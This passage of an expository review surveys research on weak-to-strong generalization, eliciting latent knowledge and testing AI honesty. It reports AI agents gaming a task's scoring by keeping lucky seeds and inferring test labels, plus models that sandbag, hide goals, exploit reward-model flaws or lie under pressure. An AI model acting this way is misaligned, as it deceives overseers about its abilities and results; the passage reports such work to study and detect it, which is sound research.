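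Researchers can also train models directly to agree with people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) used 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people to adjust a model's features to match people's judgments, including how uncertain people were. This is a modest way of explicitly adding a human prior, using judgments about which things are alike. Imitative generalization would instead use judgments about which explanations are plausible.

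### Extending a category from a few examples

In the closest comparisons with a human prior, people and models extend the same few examples. In the number game, a program produces some numbers up to 100 and the player judges which others it might produce. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) gives language models such questions, for example whether a program that produced 64 and 96 would also produce 49.

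The standard Bayesian account of the game assumes that the program draws at random from some set of numbers. If a set h has |h| members and contains all n examples, the probability of drawing those examples is (1/|h|)ⁿ. Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times more probable if the program draws from the powers of two. A program that draws from all the even numbers would rarely pick only powers of two. With a single example, the ratio is only about 8 to 1, so the prior matters much more than with four.

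Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that this kind of model described people better than it described language models. People could generalize from one example, while language models needed more. People also switched flexibly between rules, such as "powers of two", and similarity, such as "numbers near 16", whereas the language models relied more on mathematical rules. That preference is not unreasonable, but it differs from the human prior, and the difference matters most when there are few examples.

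*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats the amount of data language models need as evidence that networks don't start with human-like inductive biases. But it also argues that pretraining can supply biases for learning from a few examples and for combining known parts, especially when it includes meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning tasks. Lake and Baroni (2023) provide the clearest case in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Someone who understands "skip" and "jump twice" also understands "skip twice", and critics have long said that neural networks lack this ability. Lake and Baroni trained a network on a changing stream of tasks that required such combinations, and it then handled new combinations about as systematically as people did.

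This shows that an ordinary kind of network can acquire a human-like bias, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build one in. It is weaker evidence that networks already have such biases, because the researchers chose the training tasks to produce this one.

People and models still differ when they receive a written definition instead of examples. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gave people and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, different definitions of bias and asked them to rate texts. Changing the definition generally moved the models' ratings more than people's. The researchers suggest that people already have a broad idea of bias, so a definition of one kind reminds them of related kinds, while models apply the wording more literally. The models' reported confidence barely changed, even when a new definition changed their ratings substantially.

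The literal reading is the intended one if the definition's author chose every word carefully, but people's looser reading is closer to what the author meant if the definition was a rough description of something readers would recognize.

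## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones

In nearly all the experiments so far, the training labels were correct, and the question was which rule a network would learn from them. But supervisors make mistakes, and a network that fits their labels exactly will repeat those mistakes. A network can do better than its supervisors only if it learns the rule they were trying to apply and departs from their labels where they misapplied it.

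In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far this happens. They used a small language model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a much larger one as a stand-in for future systems whose work people cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Because they had the correct answers, they could see what the large model did where the small one was wrong.

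### Three training runs

The experiment compares three models on each task:

1. The weak supervisor, or teacher, is a small pretrained model. The researchers fine-tune it on half of a dataset with correct labels and then use it to label the other half.
2. The student is a large pretrained model, which they fine-tune on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. The ceiling is the same large model after fine-tuning on correct labels.

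The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each word stands for that model's accuracy on new questions. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if its labels had been correct scores 1.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The researchers tested them on three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling, or predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward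 when they train assistants.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their teachers in virtually every setting, which is surprising because the training only rewarded them for reproducing the teacher's labels. With unlimited data, a student able to represent the teacher's behavior should copy it perfectly, for a PGR of 0. With limited data, what the student learns depends on its inductive bias, and the results suggest that the correct rule is easier for large pretrained models to learn than the correct rule plus the teacher's errors.

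The result is weakest in reward modeling, the task that matters most for alignment because its labels express what people want. The students recovered only about a tenth of the gap there. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same teacher. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had suppressed an ability the model already had.

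### Which errors the students copied

If a teacher is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student will agree with it on 60% of them. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers considerably more than a perfect student would, so they were copying some of the errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This finding supports optimism about generalization more than any other in the study.

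Students copied more of their teachers' errors as training went on. In reward modeling, when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy rose at first but began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training data. No examples had been repeated by then, so the student must have been learning the teacher's errors as a pattern rather than memorizing them. On the language tasks, stopping when the student's accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger system wouldn't have.

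The researchers' most successful remedy was an extra term in the loss, which they call the confidence loss. It amounts to training the student towards a mixture of the teacher's answer and its own:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student leans towards "yes". At full strength, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so training now pushes the student further towards "yes" even though the teacher's answer was "no".

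This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary training. The method also used the fact that half of the correct answers were "yes" to set the threshold between the student's "yes" and "no" answers.

No method worked in every setting. In chess, results improved when the smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which then taught a larger one still. The same procedure did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modeling. For reward modeling, extra training on the text of the dialogues, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. The two-stage fine-tuning that had protected pretrained features in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues brought no improvement.

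The researchers also trained linear probes on correct labels to test how easily the right answer could be read from a model's features. The probe was 72% accurate on average on the pretrained model. After fine-tuning on weak labels, it was 78% accurate, close to the 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct concept easier to find in the model's features, which contained more information about it than the student's own answers showed.

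### Why the results may be too good

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from people supervising a more capable system. Both differences probably make the results look better than they should.

The strong models may have been unusually bad at imitating the weak models that labeled their training data. Pretraining did little to teach GPT-4 how a far smaller model would misjudge a question about ethics. But it does reward predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so a model may learn to imitate human judgments more easily than those of a weaker model.

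The researchers tested an extreme version of this concern by adding a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is correct". The student could then reproduce the labels by copying one word. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains. No developer would give a model its supervisor's answer this way, but a model that predicts people well could infer it.

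In a milder test, the researchers fitted both teacher and student to features from the same model but let the teacher use only some of them. The student could then reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The student's improvement therefore depends more on how predictable the errors are than on how many there are.

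The other difference is that the students had probably already read something close to the answers, for example in forum discussions of science questions like those in the tests. The researchers call this pretraining leakage. In that case, the teacher's labels only had to indicate which task was meant. In fact, for many of the language tasks, showing the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them. A future system may know things that no person has written down, and weak labels may be worse at bringing out that knowledge.

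An experiment with images suggests that leakage is not the whole explanation. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs to train two students built on DINO, a family of models that learn from pictures without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. The students had seen no category names before this training, so they could not have been recalling the answers. But there is also no particular reason to expect them to be good at predicting AlexNet's mistakes, so the concern about imitation remains.

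### When a student must beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student is bound to do better than its teacher. Their theorem applies to tasks with numerical answers, where a model's error is the average squared distance between its answers and the truth:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

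The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's at the end of training. It measures how much of the teacher's behavior the student failed to copy.

An invented example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the truth is 2x and the teacher answers 2.3x + 0.4z, where x and z are unrelated quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. The student can only answer with multiples of x, so its closest fit to the teacher is 2.3x. That leaves a misfit of 0.4², or 0.16, and an error of 0.3², or 0.09. The student copies the teacher's error in x but can't copy its error in z, so its own error is lower by the amount of the misfit.

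The proof is a form of Pythagoras's theorem in which the teacher, the student and the truth are three points, and everything the student could learn is a region. Training moves the student to the point in this region nearest to the teacher. If the truth also lies in the region, the triangle's angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. The squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

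This argument requires the region to be convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any mixture of them. That holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer, but not in general when it adjusts the whole network, as it did in OpenAI's main experiments. The student's features must also be able to represent the true function. When they can only closely approximate it, or when data are limited, a similar inequality holds with extra error terms.

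Charikar and colleagues checked this on molecular property prediction, with eight small teachers for one dataset. Each student's error was between 0.04 and 0.17 higher than its teacher's error minus the misfit, so the conditions held only roughly. The teacher with the lowest error minus misfit still produced the best student.

They also had the better model teach the worse one. The misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost by departing from its teacher. So the size of a student's disagreement with its supervisor does not show whether the student is right. To conclude that it is, someone also has to know that the student's features suit the task better. Being larger does not guarantee this, since a larger network that had learned its features from too little data did worse than the smaller one.

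*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, but for an unusual kind of training. Ordinary training penalizes the student for giving low probability to answers that the teacher gives high probability, whereas the theorem applies to training that penalizes the student for giving high probability to answers that the teacher gives low probability. The student must also be a mixture of many simple classifiers. The guarantee therefore does not cover the way Burns and colleagues trained their students.

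There is also a limit on how much a student can gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed for classification that

teacher's error − student's error ≤ C × √disagreement,

where C is a constant and the disagreement is the quantity that training on the teacher's labels tries to reduce. The more successful the training, the less the student can improve on its teacher. Yao and colleagues proved something similar about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too.

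This mathematics makes the worry about human simulators more precise. A model that can represent its supervisor's mistakes, and has enough data to learn them, has a misfit close to zero and therefore almost no gain. In the invented example, a student that could also use z would have copied the teacher completely.

### Errors that students correct and errors they inherit

A student model can learn features that its teacher lacks the capacity to learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple linear network teaching a more powerful one. The data contain easy signals and hard signals, which the paper compares to a dog's face and its tail. The linear teacher can learn to recognize faces, but it does no better than chance on examples that contain only the hard signal. Many examples contain both signals, and the teacher labels most of these correctly because of the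 face. The student can learn about tails from these examples, and can then classify pictures that show only the tail.

When data were plentiful, the student reached almost perfect accuracy on new examples while it still disagreed with some of the teacher's labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training the student until it fitted every label, its accuracy fell nearly to the teacher's level. OpenAI's language models had shown a similar rise and fall in accuracy.

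Spurious cues are harder to correct because they make a teacher consistently wrong. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied tasks in which most examples of a class share a misleading background, such as grass behind cows or desert behind camels, while a minority do not. They varied the size of this minority separately in the teacher's training data and in the data that the teacher labels for the student. With enough labels, the student always improved on its teacher if the minority's share was the same in both datasets. If the shares differed, the gain shrank and could vanish, no matter how many labels the student received.

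In their example, the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data but 10% of the student's, and the test has equal numbers from both groups. If the two models also represent the background in completely different ways, the part of the teacher's error that comes from the spurious cue is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01, and the student's to (0.1 − 0.4)², or 0.09. The student still averages out some of the teacher's random errors, but if the groups differ enough, it performs worse than its teacher.

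Tests with pretrained image models on four datasets followed the same pattern. When a teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the student gained less if its own pictures were more balanced, even though balancing is the obvious precaution against a spurious cue. The teacher had labeled the extra minority pictures, and it did worst on those. Liu and colleagues got better results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

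According to the same theory, a student gains more when its features differ from its teacher's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how much language models' mistakes overlap and similarly found that students gained more from teachers whose knowledge complemented their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a strong model will be less likely to correct the errors of an AI supervisor, because it will tend to make the same ones.

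### Training without a supervisor

If labels mainly indicate which of its abilities a model should use, one could try training a model without supplying any. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, describes a method that searches for a suitable set of labels using the model itself. The model should assign each label a high probability given all the others, and the labels should not contradict one another, as they would if two different answers to the same sum were both marked correct. The model is then trained on these labels.

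This worked about as well as training on correct labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and whether statements are true. Because no supervisor supplied the concepts these tasks require, the result is strong evidence that pretrained models already contain them. It supports the claim that networks favor the rules people would choose, at least for concepts common in human text.

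The method failed when the intended concept was not salient to the model, meaning that the model would not readily use it to sort the examples. The researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. A model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in a set of unlabeled poems suggests that this is the feature to sort by, and the results were no better than chance. A few labels or a plain statement of the preference would supply the missing information.

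### Nine AI agents and a production model

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents looked for better ways to learn from weak labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including ordinary training on weak labels and a form of elicitation without labels. The best performance gap recovered (PGR) they achieved was 0.23.

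Then they gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different and deliberately vague starting idea. The agents designed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without separate starting ideas soon settled on similar approaches and made much less progress. Even so, their result was almost three times the human one, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

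One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, applies Bayes' theorem to each label. It uses the student's own answers before training as the prior and weights the teacher's label by an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind. Suppose the student gives answer B odds of 9 to 1, and the teacher, which is right 70% of the time on such examples, labels the answer A. The odds for B become 9/1 × 3/7, or 27 to 7, so the student trains on a 79% probability for B. Where the teacher is unreliable, the student mostly learns from its own earlier answers. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a direction in the student's internal features that consistently separates true from false, and uses the teacher's labels to decide which end is "true". The labels also influence which examples the student trains on.

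The figure of 0.97 should be treated with some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified attempts to game the task, but scores based on correct labels still guided the whole search. People supervising a stronger system would lack that information.

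A fairer test is to try the methods on tasks that the agents had not used in their search. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the best human result on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student could do much less on code.

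They also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people found helpful. It improved accuracy by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they did not ask for those preferences in the best way, because they only had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study, this method had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at this scale.

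### How much comes from the student's own generalization

PGR is flawed as evidence about generalization because it measures a student's progress from the teacher's accuracy, and a large pretrained model may be far more accurate than its teacher before it sees any weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also reported students' accuracy before training on weak labels, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science.

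| Average accuracy | OLMo2-13B as student | Qwen3-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

After ordinary training on weak labels, the first student has a PGR of 0.83 and the second 0.97. The same formula gives 0.81 and 0.78 for the students before this training. Training on weak labels gave the first student only 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have given it, compared with 87% for the second. Almost all of the first student's PGR therefore reflects abilities from pretraining, and two experiments with similar PGRs can differ greatly in what the student learned from its teacher.

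The filter in the table is a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer is right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on correct labels from a different set of multiple-choice questions, so it does not rely on the student's generalization alone. It worked well on new questions in the same format, but poorly on other kinds of tasks, such as chess.

In the other experiments too, default generalization accounts for only a modest part of the best results. On OpenAI's language tasks with the largest gap between teacher and student, students reached a PGR of about 0.25 by default and nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss. On Anthropic's chat task, default generalization accounted for at most 0.23 of the 0.97 PGR. In reward modeling, it gave a PGR of about 0.1. Pretrained students tend to improve on flawed labels, as the optimistic view predicts, but by default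 most of the gap remains on the tasks closest to what people want from an assistant.

The added methods are still partly evidence for that view. The confidence loss, the Bayesian correction and the search for coherent labels all give the student's own predictions more weight relative to the supervisor's labels. They could not work unless those predictions, which came from pretraining, were often better than the labels. But researchers also chose these methods by checking them against correct answers. Burns and colleagues did so many times, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Where there are no correct answers, a developer has to choose a method on other tasks and hope that it carries over, and the tests on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 show how uncertain that is.

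Another weakness of all three methods is that they strengthen whichever answers are most natural for the student, on the assumption that these are the true ones. In most of the experiments, the obvious alternative to the truth was a small language model's judgment, and there is little reason for that to be natural for a large model. In the vault, the alternative would be what a person watching the video would conclude. Such answers are also confident and consistent with one another, so neither property would necessarily favor the honest reporter over the human simulator.

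## Tests of honesty on questions the supervisor cannot check

To tell an honest reporter from a human simulator, an experimenter must know more than the supervisor does. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposed creating this gap artificially. Experimenters pick questions whose answers they know, train a model as though they could check its answers to only some of them, and then grade its answers to the rest.

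### The translation proposal

Christiano's main example is a model like GPT-3 that has read a lot of English and French but few translations. An English speaker wants to ask it about French sentences. With a textbook and a dictionary, she can check answers about grammar and word meanings, but she can't check whether the writer sounds angry or sad. She fine-tunes the model on the questions she can check, and bilingual people then grade its answers about tone.

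| Does training directly reward this? | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the knowledge to predict French text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving plausible answers about it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving accurate answers about it | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row makes this a test of honesty. A model that predicts French well must already make some use of tone, so a bad answer about tone suggests that the model understands more than it reports.

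Christiano expected the experiment to fail without the second row. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means angry" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. She can penalize such answers, as well as answers that contradict one another. Training would then leave models that tell the truth and models that bluff convincingly. Even so, Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

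He wanted three to five categories of question rather than a thousand, because he thought the real problem would involve only a few large jumps. People can answer the easiest questions quickly and the next category with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the hardest they never find the right answer. A developer can train on any number of questions from the first three categories and still have no examples from the fourth.

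### Which reporter is easier to learn

Christiano feared that training would favor the human simulator because the labels would contain predictable errors and the model would already have machinery for predicting people. Both concerns also arise with the vault. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that changing the loss function wouldn't necessarily help, since a model could learn to game the new one.

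An honest reporter translates what a model represents into words, which is the same task on every question. Christiano thought this translation was more likely to generalize than good decision-making, because no single rule produces good decisions. He also thought that bluffing consistently is hard. To keep its answers about tone coherent under any amount of questioning, a model must have learned what people mean by the words involved, and at that point telling the truth may be the easiest way to answer.

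A commenter on the proposal put the probability of a negative result at more than 80%. The commenter argued that training for plausible answers is known to produce answers that are plausible but often wrong, and that a whole range of policies between complete honesty and constant bluffing would fit the training data. Christiano replied that nobody had seriously tried stricter checks, such as asking several questions about one text and comparing the answers. But he agreed that a failure would count only against optimism about generalization, not against scalable oversight, in which people use AI assistance to check answers they couldn't check alone.

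Another exchange considered a hypothetical mixed result, in which a model trained on correct answers about tone is coherent but wrong 10% of the time, and one trained only for coherence is wrong 17% of the time. The difference could mean that the second model bluffs, or that it never quite learned what people mean by tone. Christiano said he would tentatively call this result negative. The experiments that followed mostly produced mixed results like this one.

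### Alice, Bob and the probe

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can answer a question correctly but sometimes give a different answer. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model prompted with Bob's name should reject 45 + 36 = 81 and accept 45 + 36 = 91. Fine-tuning each of eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

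The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on only the prompts with Alice's name. From these prompts, a probe can learn to detect either whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to call it true. Both rules fit Alice's prompts perfectly but give different answers on Bob's.

They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for untruthful and truthful contexts, so they had mostly learned to detect truth rather than predict the model's next answer. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Recovery fell to 75%, an average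 AUROC of about 0.79, where 0.53 would be no recovery and 0.87 would be full recovery. It ranged from 92% on the sentiment of a text to 40% on science questions.

The depth of the probe also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers generalized less predictably.

Two methods for training probes without labels gave less encouraging results. Both look for a direction in the activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but they recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on all the data, including Bob's answers. Logical consistency was not enough to pick out the truth once the data contained a second coherent way of answering.

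The experiment supports the view that a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while saying something else. But these models had learned the facts first, and light fine-tuning then taught them to make a fairly simple error when a certain name appeared. A model that had learned from the start to say what people would conclude might not keep the truth so separate from what it says.

### From easy questions to hard ones

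Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, worked with models' ordinary answers instead of their internal activity. They sorted questions by difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. Then they trained models on easy questions, or put easy examples in the prompt, and tested them on hard ones. Their measure was the supervision gap recovered:

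SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised),

where each word stands for accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or none. If a model scores 50% untrained, 68% after easy examples and 70% after hard ones, the SGR is 18/20, or 90%. Unlike the performance gap recovered, this measure starts from what the model could do before training.

The main experiments used Llama-2-70B on four public datasets, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data could even be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes. Performance sometimes began to fall when the training questions were much easier than the test questions.

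This is evidence against one form of human simulation. A model that imitated a labeler who understands only high school science would have answered the college questions badly, and these models did not. But the college questions had answer keys, so somebody knew the answers and had probably written about the subject. A model that answers as a well-informed person would gets the same score as an honest one. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge and skills from pretraining regardless of difficulty. Current models answer most of these questions correctly without any examples, so repeating the test on them would leave little gap for easy examples to close.

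### What reward models pick up instead

Developers train assistants on the scores of reward models, so it matters which standard a reward model has learned. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model that had learned to favor instruction-following answers in one setting would still favor them in another. They used 69 pairs of training and test distributions in eight categories.

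By default, the reward models did not learn to judge whether a response followed instructions, and instead favored personas that resemble internet text. For instance, if people online usually answer a question with a popular myth, such a model would prefer the myth even if the instructions asked for accuracy. Methods that read a model's internal representations generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still often failed to separate following instructions from behaviors that merely accompany it. Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 hardest pairs into a benchmark.

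The results of Hase and colleagues and of Clymer and colleagues are consistent if pretraining supplies skills more reliably than the intended standard. Hard physics questions require more of the same skill as easy ones. In many of the GENIES tests, standards that had agreed in training gave different answers, and pretraining on internet text made the model more likely to follow the internet's standard. This is a problem for the claim that pretraining on human text makes the intended rule easy to learn, because it also makes some unintended rules easy to learn.

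### Five settings in which a model says what it doesn't believe

Those reward models are now old, and later work has tested honesty in deployed assistants. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used versions of Anthropic's Claude that make false statements in certain situations. They define a lie as a statement the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They therefore had to show what the model believes, and they did so differently in each setting.

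| Setting | The false statement | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | A wrong choice when the user hints at a harmful purpose | The right choice when the same question is neutral |
| Password lock | A wrong answer to a math problem | At least 75% accuracy on that problem when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | A denial that the prompt contains an instruction in cipher | Obedience to such instructions, including new ones |
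| Hidden goal | A denial that it exploits flaws in reward models | Hints of the goal when researchers start its answer for it or have it write as another character |
| Role pressure | A false claim that suits its assigned role | The true answer when there is no pressure |

The researchers fine-tuned each model on honest answers to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception, without using labels or examples from any of these settings. In one of the training prompts, the model plays an automotive adviser with instructions in its system prompt to play down serious faults. When a user asks whether it has deceptive goals, the model learns to admit the instruction. The researchers then tested whether this honesty carried over to ciphers, passwords and hidden goals.

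Honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code, web text or ordinary instructions had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain didn't come merely from disrupting a fragile habit of lying. The secret constraint test is the closest to Christiano's proposal, because an overseer without the cipher can't tell whether the model's denial is true. The best method on that test reached an honesty rate near or above 80%. The hidden goal test was much harder, with honesty training alone reaching 36% and prompting alone reaching 10%.

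These averages depend on how the researchers chose the cases. For example, they kept only the harm-pressure questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 got wrong under pressure, so honesty there started at 0%. It is also less clear in some settings what the model believes. A password-locked model might believe its wrong answers. To check this, the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user. The continuation included an admission of error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones.

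Asking a model about its own statements worked surprisingly well. When the researchers showed a model one of its own transcripts and asked whether it contained falsehoods, the average AUROC was 0.82. Honesty training and a suitable prompt raised this to 0.88. Training a model to lie about something did not reliably teach it to defend the lie elsewhere. Truth probes, which looked promising in the quirky models, gave poor early results in two of the settings, and the researchers dropped them.

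They also tried to give the models a separate persona that only tells the truth. This worked no better than general honesty training, and the persona sometimes lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) had more success with a similar idea. On a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in reward models, an honest persona detected the behavior with 96% accuracy. Even in an empty conversation, with no example of the behavior to judge, it often listed the specific tricks the model had learned. The paper acknowledges that some of the accuracy probably comes from shortcuts in the training data, which another model had generated.

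### Models that withhold facts they know

Most of these models lie because researchers trained or pushed them to, and that behavior may be unusually easy to undo. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese open-weight models, whose developers trained them for other reasons. They often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false statements about them. Occasionally the same model answers the same question correctly, which suggests that it has the information.

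The researchers wrote 960 questions with GPT-5.2's help and kept 90 that the model Qwen3-32B answered badly. They listed more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and had a different model verify each one. Then they counted how many of these facts a censored model got right over ten attempts at each question. The smaller of their two main models got 26% right at first and 73% after training on general honesty data. That data didn't cover the censored topics, so the model must have already learned the additional facts before this training.

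Other methods worked without any training. In one, the researchers put the question in a document that quotes a censored Chinese AI and then an "unbiased AI", and had the model continue from there. In another, they put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. Both methods also greatly improved the answers of much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

The success of the "unbiased AI" fits the theory that a pretrained model can play many characters. But filling the prompt with random conversations also made the answers more honest, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. These methods may interfere with the habit of censorship without strengthening any tendency to be honest, so part of the effect may not be evidence that the model is honest beneath a thin layer of censorship. No method removed all the false statements.

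When a censored model judged its own answers as though another model had written them, it did nearly as well as an uncensored judge. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

### Lie detectors that learn the setting

If models can already recognize many of their own lies, training should make them better at it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. To establish what a model believed, they asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate examples with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows that a contradiction between two answers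 may often be confusion or chance.

They fine-tuned models from the Gemma-3 family to detect half of the lie types. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. More varied training data didn't help. Where detection did transfer, it was between lies that were superficially similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make pictures out of text characters could also spot models that played chess badly on purpose, but not models that lied about facts. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 or more without fine-tuning.

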